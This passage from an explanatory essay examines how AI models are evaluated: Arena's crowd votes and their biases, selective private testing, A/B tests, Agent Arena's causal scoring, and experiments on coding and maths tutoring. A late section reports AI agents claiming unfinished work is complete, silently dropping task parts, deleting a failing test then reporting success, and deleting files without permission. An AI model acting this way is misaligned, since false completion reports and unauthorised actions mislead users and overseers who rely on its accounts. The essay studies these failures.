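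A well-measured lead for A is therefore evidence that A's answers cause Arena's voters to pick A over B more often, on the prompts that people bring there. It doesn't show that A's answers are more often correct, because nobody has checked them. It also doesn't show whether people who use A get more done or are better off a month later. Arena now has a separate ranking, Agent Arena, which also records some of what users do, such as whether they download a file.

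The claim also applies only to Arena's voters and prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. The public vote log records each prompt's language and each vote's time, but not the voter's age, occupation or expertise, so an employer can't reweight the votes to match its own staff.

Prompts affect ratings at least as much as voters do. Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat 30 prompts on each of several topics and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. If users sent equal numbers of both, GPT-4 would win about 75% of the time, a lead of 190 rating points. If only one request in ten were about programming, it would win 58% of the time, a lead of just over 50 points, though both ratings would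 be accurate for the users who produced them.

The mix of prompts on Arena has changed over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a detailed critique of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculated that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Mathematics and coding prompts also became more common. A model that Arena retired in 2023 therefore earned its rating on a different mix of prompts from one that joined in 2025, even though both ratings are on the same scale.

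### The case for votes

Arena's defenders point first to its questions, which come from users who want them answered. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, including poetry, medical queries and database programming, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. Users also keep asking new questions, so a developer can't train on all the answers in advance, as it can, by accident or on purpose, with a published test.

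Singh and colleagues found that, among the prompts Arena sent to their own models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. They worry that a developer who has one month's prompts gains an advantage in the next month's battles. That concern is fair, but the figures also imply that about nine in ten prompts did not recur the following month, whereas a fixed test repeats the same questions every time.

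Votes also don't require an answer key, so they can be used for tasks with no correct answer, such as writing an email to decline a wedding invitation. The person who has to send the email votes according to their own taste. To score it objectively, a researcher would have to write rules about warmth, length and excuses, and the scores would then reflect the researcher's taste instead.

The defenders' more principled argument is that ordinary users are entitled to judge. LMArena calls human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and concludes that everyone should be able to contribute to AI progress. In its FAQ, Arena adds that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". The argument is convincing for tone and style, but weaker for a question about drug doses, where the user may be unable to check the answer.

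The last argument is that people compare two things more consistently than they rate one. Chiang and colleagues chose paired votes partly for this reason, since thousands of strangers would not apply a scoring guide the same way. The site's records are now some of the best evidence for that choice.

### Why votes hold steadier than ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a preprint from November, examines whether people judge the same AI model more harshly over time. It uses 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and keeps only battles between models that could not have changed, such as dated versions that the developer had frozen. Any change in the verdicts on such a pair must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

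A "both are bad" vote works as an absolute rating, since it means neither answer was good enough. The share of these votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

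Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each answer has a quality, q, and the voter accepts only answers that reach a threshold, r. She votes "both are bad" if neither answer reaches r, and otherwise picks the one with the higher q. If A's answer has a quality of 6 and B's has a quality of 5, a voter with a threshold of 4 votes for A. If better models elsewhere have raised her threshold to 7, she rejects both, although A's answer is still better than B's.

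The rise also appeared among the same voters over time, so it did not come only from sceptics replacing enthusiasts. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023. The study identifies voters by their network addresses, which people sometimes share. The data contain no prompt text, so questions may have become harder in ways the recorded labels missed, although the rise persisted on easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages.

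A company that tracks the share of thumbs-up for an unchanged chatbot could therefore see it fall month after month and wrongly conclude that an update had broken something. Conversely, someone who looked only at the share of "both are bad" votes on Arena would have missed a real improvement. Across the whole site, that share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though an average model from August 2024 would be expected to win about 78% of the time against one from May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 points.

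Companies can correct for the drift by keeping an old, unchanged model in use as a reference. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly trend estimated from other frozen models, the average rise for a given model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### How often voters and experts agree

Votes could be consistent and still be wrong. To check their quality, Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave graduate students at Berkeley the questions and answers without the models' names, and asked them to check the facts with a search engine. The students took three to five minutes per battle.

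| GPT-4-Turbo against | Crowd agrees with expert 1 | Crowd agrees with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues consider this good agreement, especially as the experts also disagreed with each other. But the figures are less impressive given how lopsided the contests were. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. Because both usually picked the stronger model, they would have agreed on about 75% of battles even if their choices had been otherwise unrelated. They actually agreed on 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between crowd and expert, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points higher than this calculation predicts. The calculation ignores ties, so it is only approximate, but it suggests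 that voters identify the better model much more reliably than the better answer in a given battle.

The crowd also saw a smaller gap than the experts did. GPT-4-Turbo won 76.3% of the crowd's votes against GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 82.5% and 89.4% of the two experts' votes. On Arena's scale, these are leads of about 200, 270 and 370 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If so, votes may understate the lead of a model whose main advantage is factual accuracy.

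Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, is much more critical. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer included the false claim that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

The 52% figure deserves caution because Surge AI has a commercial interest in persuading developers that free votes can't replace paid experts, and because disagreeing with a vote doesn't prove it wrong. Disagreement should also be higher when the two models are close, since fewer battles then have an obvious winner. But judging the cake pan example takes no expertise, and it shows that a voter can prefer a false answer to a true one even when a minute of arithmetic would show which is correct.

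### Length, formatting and other influences

Some answers may win because of how they look. A long answer with headings, bold type and bullet points can seem thorough to someone who skims it. Surge AI complains that the leaderboard rewards "what feels right, not what is right", and lists bullet points, bold text and emojis among the usual tricks.

Arena's remedy is called style control. As Arena explains in the FAQ, the Bradley-Terry method is easy to extend with additional features, and style control works in this way. In its simplest form, the formula becomes

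P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B + b × x)/400)),

where x is the difference in style between the two answers and b is the number of points that each unit of style is worth.

In an invented example, x is the difference in length, measured in hundreds of words. A's answers average 200 words longer than B's, and A has an ordinary lead of 35 points. If every extra hundred words adds 15 points, length accounts for 30 of those 35. The style-controlled lead is 5 points, so A would win only 51% of votes between answers of equal length.

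Arena can estimate b because the gap in length between two models' answers varies from battle to battle. If A wins more often when it writes much more than B than when they write about the same amount, Arena attributes the extra wins to length. It handles formatting the same way, with a separate term for each feature.

The weakness of style control is that models are paired at random, but the lengths of their answers are not random. A may write its longest answers on questions where it knows the most. The estimate of b would then include some of the effect of knowledge, and style control would wrongly remove that effect from A's rating. When a warning about a side effect makes an answer both longer and better, a regression can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of quality. Showing voters the same content at two different lengths would better test the effect of length alone.

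Style control also can't adjust for a feature that nobody has measured. Words and headings are easy to count, but flattery, warmth and unjustified confidence are much harder to measure. An answer that begins by praising the user's question is barely longer than one that doesn't, so adjusting for length does little to correct for flattery. Even with a perfect adjustment, the votes would still measure users' approval.

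A firm that wants to know which chatbot its staff would enjoy more should look at the unadjusted votes, because staff will see the answers at their full length. The adjusted ranking is more useful to someone who suspects that a model is winning on presentation and wants to know how much of its lead remains without that advantage.

In March 2026, Arena began interrupting 10% of users' conversations with a single model and turning them into blind battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena began counting these votes in May 2026 and added a term for each bias to the formula.

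If chance decides which side a model appears on, the preference for the left should even out over many votes. The company advantage would remain, because more people start conversations with a popular company's models, which would give that company's models the advantage in more battles. Without the correction, a company's popularity could raise its models' ratings even though every vote was blind.

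### Close contests and dishonest votes

The top of a ranking can be fragile even when it rests on a great many votes. Chen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that dropping a handful of preferences can change which model comes first. This can happen because the leading models are so close. If A has beaten B 501 times and lost 499 times, deleting three of A's wins puts B ahead. Those three votes have to be chosen deliberately, since removing three at random would usually leave A ahead. It makes sense to treat the two models as tied. A lead of 100 points from the same number of votes would be harder to overturn.

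Dishonest votes are also more likely to change the ranking when two models are close. People can sometimes recognise a model by its style, so someone with a stake in the result could vote for it whenever they think they see it. In a simplified case where two models have split 10,000 votes evenly, about 200 extra votes for one would give it a 7-point lead, equal to the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The real number would differ because ratings also depend on battles with other models.

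Chiang and colleagues tried to detect suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. A long run of unusual votes is unlikely to be chance, though a single one means little. They tested the method on 25 normal users and 25 they had already identified as anomalous, for instance because they had typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 anomalous users. This was a small trial of an early method, and a careful cheat would presumably be harder to catch than someone who repeatedly types "hi".

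### Private tests and the best of many scores

Developers can improve their position in a more respectable way, by testing many unreleased versions of a model in private and then publishing the score of only the one they release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues mainly object that Arena let some developers do this. They work mostly at Cohere, an AI company, and at universities, and some of them had submitted models to Arena. They combined several sources covering about two million battles and 243 models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period.

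Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck and the highest has usually had the most luck. With 1,000 votes for each version, the typical error in a score is about 11 points. The best of 10 identical versions would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

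Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by submitting several copies and keeping the best score.

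The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. The critics' paper gives two different results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These can't both describe the same simulation, since more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, and that the critics chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena calculates that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it would fade to zero as new votes came in.

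Both estimates can be right, because they measure different things. Arena's figure measures the effect of luck, which new votes remove. But a developer's 27 versions differ. One may be chattier, another more cautious, and another more likely to use lists. If voters prefer the chatty one, it will keep its lead however many votes arrive. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if "best" means most pleasing to Arena's voters. But if the chatty version is no more accurate than the others, the developer has used private tests to learn what wins votes, and a reader who takes the ranking as a measure of general ability will be misled.

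Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by Arena's first public response for a similar reason. Arena had emphasised that it publishes scores only for the models that developers release. In his view, this does not address the problem that a company can test dozens of models and release only the one that scores best. The unpublished scores would also have been evidence of how reliably that company builds good models.

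### Who gets the data

Developers who take part in more battles also see more of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data up to April 2025 and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected to an early version of the last figure because it left out open-weight models such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The critics' two categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the figures but disagree about whether the split is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies have more of them.

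To see whether such data can raise a score, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small language model the same amount of training but varied how much of the material came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

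| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The critics' summary reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%, though the model only drew level with its opponent. Arena points out that this set of prompts, called Arena-Hard, is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not prove that the model would have gained as much on the live site. The critics anticipated this objection by noting that Arena-Hard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's own. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's material.

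Even so, the table is a controlled comparison, in which one measure of quality more than doubled while another fell slightly. Training on the Arena data helped the model score higher with a judge of chat answers but did not improve its general knowledge. A buyer who saw only the first column would expect the third model to be far more capable than the first.

Finally, the critics counted 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing to users, though its official list of retired models had only 47. Because users' questions change over time, removing a model can skew the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D was removed before the second task became common, its old losses still counted in B's favour, and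 B ranked higher than it should have.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out its rules, Arena promises a public list of retired models. Once Arena starts to test a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score whatever it is. Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least a fifth of battles must be between two public models.

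The rules are also stricter about which model a score belongs to. In 2025 Arena ranked a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had been customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). A developer that wants a score on the day of an early release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one the public will get. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

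The critics had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. Arena's current rules include neither measure. Developers may test several versions of an unreleased model, as far as Arena's capacity allows, and may withdraw any of them. Arena privately sends them the results, along with conversations from the tests to help them improve their models. Fresh votes after release will correct the score of a version that scored well by luck, but they won't lower the score of a version the developer picked because voters liked its manner.

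## Randomised tests on live users

In a blind vote, a user judges two answers before using either. A company that runs its own AI product can follow its users for longer with an A/B test, in which it randomly gives each user one of two versions. Users go on with their ordinary work, often unaware of the test, and the company compares what the two groups do.

### What an A/B test identifies

Suppose a chatbot company gives version A to 50,000 randomly chosen users and version B to another 50,000. Over the next week, 4,000 users of A (8%) and 4,600 users of B (9.2%) click a thumbs-up at least once. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points either way, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Because the company assigned the versions at random, it can conclude that B caused more people to click.

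If version B gets more thumbs-up than version A in a randomised test, the company can't conclude that B gives better answers. B might be more accurate, but it might also flatter people more, or end each answer by asking whether it helped, which reminds users to rate it. Any of these would cause a real rise in thumbs-up. To find out whether B is more accurate, the company has to measure accuracy in the same test, for example by checking a random sample of each version's answers.

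The company also has to report thumbs-up as a share of all 50,000 users in each group. A share of ratings alone would again leave out unhappy users who close the window before rating.

### When the effect fades

People often use a new feature more at first simply because it is new, which experimenters call a novelty effect. For example, a chatbot's playful new manner might lower use by 2% in the long run, but curiosity could add 12 percentage points in the first week, with that boost halving each week afterwards.

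| Week | Lasting effect | Novelty | Measured effect on messages per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +12 | +10% |
| 2 | −2 | +6 | +4% |
| 3 | −2 | +3 | +1% |
| 4 | −2 | +1.5 | −0.5% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 7%, and the company would adopt a version that people end up using less. Each weekly figure correctly estimates the effect in that week, so the mistake is assuming that the effect will last. A short test can also underestimate the benefit of a new version if people used to the old one need time to learn to use it well.

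Companies can look for such effects by plotting the gap between the versions week by week, or by keeping a small random group on the old version for months after the launch. They can also look separately at new customers, who have never used the old version. Separating them doesn't bias the comparison, because each person was already a new or existing customer before being randomly assigned a version.

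Running a test for longer doesn't help if the company records each outcome too early. A programmer may approve some code on Monday and discover on Friday that it deletes customer data. If the company records only her approval on Monday, it will count the code as a success even if the test runs for a year.

### How Agent Arena assigns models

The largest public test of this kind with a published method comes from Arena, the company behind the blind votes. Arena launched its Agent Mode on 4 June, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). An agent is a language model with tools and software that let it act, for example by running commands, searching the web and writing files. *Agent Arena* (Arena, 2026) describes how the company ranks models by what happens when people give these agents real work. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved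 research or looking things up.

Arena randomly chooses one model for each session instead of showing two answers side by side. *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (Arena, 2026) adds that the model's name stays hidden even after the user gives feedback, unlike in the blind votes.

Random assignment also gives useful information about things other than opinions, such as cost. Arena can calculate the exact cost of each session, and it found that some models with low list prices cost more in practice. These models either took more steps per reply or needed more replies to satisfy the user.

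Most A/B tests of a product keep each user on one version, but Arena picks a model at random for every session, which limits how well it can measure lasting effects. If model X writes tangled code on Monday, the same user may get model Y on Tuesday and ask it to add a feature to that code. Because the choice is random, all the models inherit such problems about equally often, so the comparison remains fair. But the trouble X's code causes on Tuesday doesn't lower X's score, and the results can't show whether people who used only X for a month would have better software.

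### From sessions to scores

Arena calls its method causal tracing. Let Y be the outcome of a session, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let Y(t) be the outcome that the session would have had with model t. The effect of model t is

τ(t) = E[Y(t) − Y],

where Y on its own is the outcome with a model drawn from a fixed baseline, usually one that gives every model an equal chance. In other words, the score compares model t with the average model. The full formula also allows for agents with several interchangeable parts, but Arena has so far varied only the main model, which decides which tools to use.

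Arena can't observe both terms for the same session, so it estimates the effect from different sessions:

τ̂(t) = [Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions with model t] − [Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions].

The weight wᵢ is the baseline's chance of drawing the model used in session i, divided by Arena's chance of drawing it. Weights are needed because Arena may draw some models more often than others. For example, Arena might send 80% of sessions to model A and 20% to model B, while the baseline gives each a 50% chance.

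| | Sessions | Successes | Weight per session | Weighted sessions | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 500 | 350 |
| **Model B** | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 500 | 250 |

The weighted average is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, so A scores +10 points and B scores −10. Without the weights, the average would be 66%, and A would score only +4 because its own results would make up most of that average.

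Statisticians call this estimator self-normalised because it divides by the sum of the observed weights. If random assignment had sent 820 sessions to A and 180 to B, the weights would add up to 962.5. If every session had succeeded, dividing by 1,000 would give an average success rate of 96%, whereas dividing by 962.5 would give the correct 100%.

The weights also help when a model's chance of being drawn changes over time. If a new model gets a tenth of all sessions in its first week and a fiftieth in its second, each session from the second week counts five times as much as one from the first. If total traffic is the same in both weeks, the two weeks then count equally, so a week of unusually easy tasks can't dominate the model's score just because Arena drew the model more often that week. Arena then gives extra weight to recent sessions so that the ranking reflects current use.

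At launch, GPT 5.5 (High) came first with a score of +10.7 percentage points, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1. These scores depend on which other models are in the ranking. If a third model with a success rate of 90% joined the two in the example, the average would rise to 70% and A's score would fall from +10 to zero, even though its own success rate had not changed.

### What the five signals measure

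Arena applies the formula separately to each of several outcomes, which it calls signals, and then averages the results. There were five at launch.

| Signal | What Arena recorded | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Approval |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint | Approval |
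| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to fix something she had corrected | Approval |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after one failed through its own mistake | Performance |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist | Performance |

(Bash is a program for controlling a computer with typed commands.)

Arena says the ranking "goes far beyond human preference" and measures task success rates. The last two signals go beyond preference, since a command works or fails regardless of what the user thinks. But they measure how smoothly the agent worked, and an agent can run every command without an error and still produce the wrong spreadsheet. "Confirmed success" records that a user pressed a button. None of the five signals is an independent check of whether the finished work was right.

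The five signals have equal weight, so the three based on approval make up 60% of the overall score. A model 20 points above average on each of those three and 10 points below average on both performance signals would score (3 × 20 − 2 × 10) / 5 = +8, which would have placed it fifth at launch.

Steerability raises another problem because users' corrections can be wrong. An accountant's AI assistant that refuses to enter a false figure may be right to do so, but its refusal is unlikely to count as an accepted fix. Such refusals seem uncommon. Arena found that corrected agents sounded firm in 26% of cases, but declined to make the change in only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4%. These figures don't show how often the agents should have refused.

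### Counting only the sessions that went wrong

Random assignment supports a causal claim about an outcome measured in every session. But the original steerability signal covered only cases in which the user had corrected the agent, and the need for correction depended partly on the model.

Suppose models X and Y each get 1,000 randomly assigned tasks. X makes an error on 10% and fixes half of its errors after the user points them out. Y makes an error on 40% and fixes three quarters.

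| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 100 | 400 |
| Errors repaired | 50 | 300 |
| **Repair rate** | **50%** | **75%** |
| **Tasks left wrong** | **50 (5%)** | **100 (10%)** |

Y's repair rate is 25 points higher than X's, yet Y leaves twice as many tasks wrong. Even if steerability is only meant to measure how well a model responds to correction, the higher rate doesn't show that Y is better at it. Suppose that 100 of each model's tasks are hard and that both models get all of them wrong at first. Y also makes 300 errors on easier tasks, which X gets right. If Y repairs 40 of its hard errors and 260 of its easier ones, its total is still 300 repairs. But on the hard tasks, where the two can be compared, X repairs 50% and Y only 40%.

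The coin flip gave both models a similar mix of tasks, but the models' errors then determined which tasks were included in the calculation. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment may have changed. The investigator who kept data only from consenting pedestrians made the same mistake.

Arena changed the steerability score on 30 September 2026, explaining that the old score had given error-prone models extra chances to score well and had ignored work that needed no correction. The new score covers every reply that Arena can judge, and it weighs repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction resolved at once. In the invented example, a score that counted all 1,000 tasks would put X ahead by 95% to 90%.

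Bash recovery had the same flaw, since it used only sessions with a failed command. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command, so sessions without failures now improve a model's score. This is a clear improvement, but the rate still depends on how many commands a model runs. If model X runs ten commands on a task and two fail, its failure rate is 20%. If model Y runs 40 commands on the same task and four fail, its rate is 10%, although it had twice as many failures. Counting failures per task as well would show whether this matters in practice.

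Arena also replaced its simple rules for spotting failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had sometimes flagged correct tests and missed real errors. If the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, random assignment doesn't remove the resulting measurement errors. Arena (2026) reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That finding concerns preferences between answers, so it may not apply to failed commands. Comparing the judge's decisions with human ones separately for each model would show whether the judge favours some models.

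A session can also end with a different model from the one Arena randomly assigned. If a reply is likely to fail and break the session, the system may switch models so that the user can continue. Suppose this happens in 100 of a model's 1,000 sessions, and the model succeeds in 630 of the other 900. Its success rate would be 70% if the switched sessions were left out, but 63% if they counted as failures. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients change treatment during a trial, and they often analyse patients in their original randomly assigned groups. For Arena, this would mean attributing the whole session to the first model, but a good replacement could then raise the first model's score.

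On 18 November 2026, Arena updated its method again, introducing a new Agent Arena Index and revising its signals and definitions. Scores from June and late November therefore don't measure quite the same thing. After the two autumn changes, Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions, which would help readers tell whether a model had improved or only the scoring method had changed.

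### False claims of completion

Whether a user marks a task as a success also depends on what the agent tells her. If she asks for a program with tests and the agent reports that all the tests passed, she may press "approve" without running them herself. This is most likely when she has handed over the whole job. Forty-five percent of users did that in their opening message by asking for a finished product, and another 14% let the agent work autonomously.

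Such reports are sometimes false. Arena found at launch that when requests had several explicit parts, agents covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34% and silently dropped a part in 8%. It calls silently dropping a part "bluffing", because the agent presents the work as complete when it could have said what was missing.

To see how bluffing could change a ranking, let c be the share of tasks that an agent completes and u the share of its failures that users don't notice. If users approve everything that seems complete and nothing else, the share of tasks they approve is

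c + (1 − c) × u.

An honest agent that completes 90% of its tasks and admits when it fails has a 90% approval rate. A second agent completes only 85% but always claims to have finished, and users miss two thirds of its failures, so its approval rate is 85% + 15% × 2/3 = 95%. Random assignment would correctly show that the second agent causes more approvals, and that agent would score 5 points higher on "confirmed success" even though its completion rate is 5 points lower.

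In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking for failures of this kind, the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It covers three behaviours:

- *Unauthorised action* means going beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- *False attribution* means attributing something to the user that contradicts the evidence.
- *Deceptive completion* means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't.

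Arena reports that newer generations of models do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. The record of an agent's commands shows whether it ran a test, so this evidence doesn't depend on whether the user noticed.

Similar failures occur outside Arena. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. Of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, 1.8% contained severe cases of overselling success. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random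 set of sessions. Arena's random draw gives it an advantage here, provided its checks are equally accurate for every model.

A rate of about 2% would rarely overturn a large lead in confirmed success, but it could affect the ranking of close competitors. The typical rate also gives little indication of how often users are fooled. Arena could measure this directly by checking how users marked the sessions its index flags for deceptive completion. If users approved most of those sessions, a model's confirmed success would partly reflect how convincingly it presents unfinished work as finished.

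## Experiments that measured both satisfaction and performance

Agent Arena assigns models at random, but nobody independently checks whether the finished work is correct. In some smaller experiments, researchers do check. They assign people different kinds of AI assistance, or none, and record both what people thought of it and what they achieved. The results show whether the assistance people like best also helps them most.

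### Programmers and code models

In *The RealHumanEval*, 243 programmers had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. About 80% were computer science students. Some worked without AI, some had an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed, and others could ask a model questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, except that they tested GPT-4o separately after its release. A task counted as complete only if the code passed a set of hidden tests.

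Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | 6.9 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b saved programmers about a minute per task but got the lowest rating. They also accepted only 5% of its autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller CodeLlama-7b and 15% for GPT-3.5. Their comments suggest this was because its autocomplete lacked context. Programmers complained about this in more than half of their responses about the feature, for example because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. In chat it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, but this delay had no significant effect on anyone's results.

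The researchers conclude that preferences matched how helpful people said the models were, but not necessarily how well people performed with them. The evidence for an outright reversal is weak, because each condition had only 25 to 39 people and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance. The chat results are clearer. People using the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using the smaller one (confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they copied code from 27% of its replies, against 29% for the smaller model. A company comparing the two models by copied replies would have had no reason to choose the one that made its programmers faster.

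Ratings matched speed fairly well for the two highest-rated models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both seemed to save time, though only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short for the time saved to add up to an extra task.

The researchers also tracked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller one, which matches the difference in speed. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so the survival rate may be a better guide than the acceptance rate.

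Engineers can be satisfied with a coding assistant without believing that it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported time savings of less than an hour. Both figures are self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how wrong engineers' estimates of time savings can be.

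### Practising maths with a chatbot

Education is a harder test, because a tool that helps a student finish one exercise may leave her less able to do the next. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave GPT-4 to some of nearly a thousand high-school students during maths practice and later tested them without it. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no books, notes or computers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

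One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the same chatbot with hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give hints instead of answers. The third group's chatbot also had the correct solutions, so that it would not make them up.

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which had never had AI, while students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as the control group. The table converts these percentages into marks, using an invented control-group average of 40 for both the practice and the exam.

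| | Practice | Exam | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Textbook and notes** | 40 | 40 | |
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 59 | 33 | They had learned as much as the others |
| **Guided tutor** | 91 | About 40 | They had done better than the others |

Neither AI group judged its own learning correctly. According to The Hechinger Report, students did not think ChatGPT had reduced their learning, although it had. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

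The students thought better of the guided tutor than of the ordinary chatbot, as far as the two answers can be compared, and the exam results support that ranking. A school that had already decided to use one of the two could have picked the right one by asking its students. But if it had still been deciding whether to use AI at all, their answers would have made both tools look better than they were.

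The chat logs help explain the exam results. Most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Copying an answer, even a correct one, gave them little practice at solving the problem. Students may have felt they were learning because the page filled with worked solutions.

These results come from one subject in one school, at a time when chatbots were new to the students. The harm also depended on the tool's design, since a different set of instructions largely prevented it. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that the safeguards in this second version avoided a loss, but students who used it did not learn more than those who had no AI.

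### When students like AI and learn more

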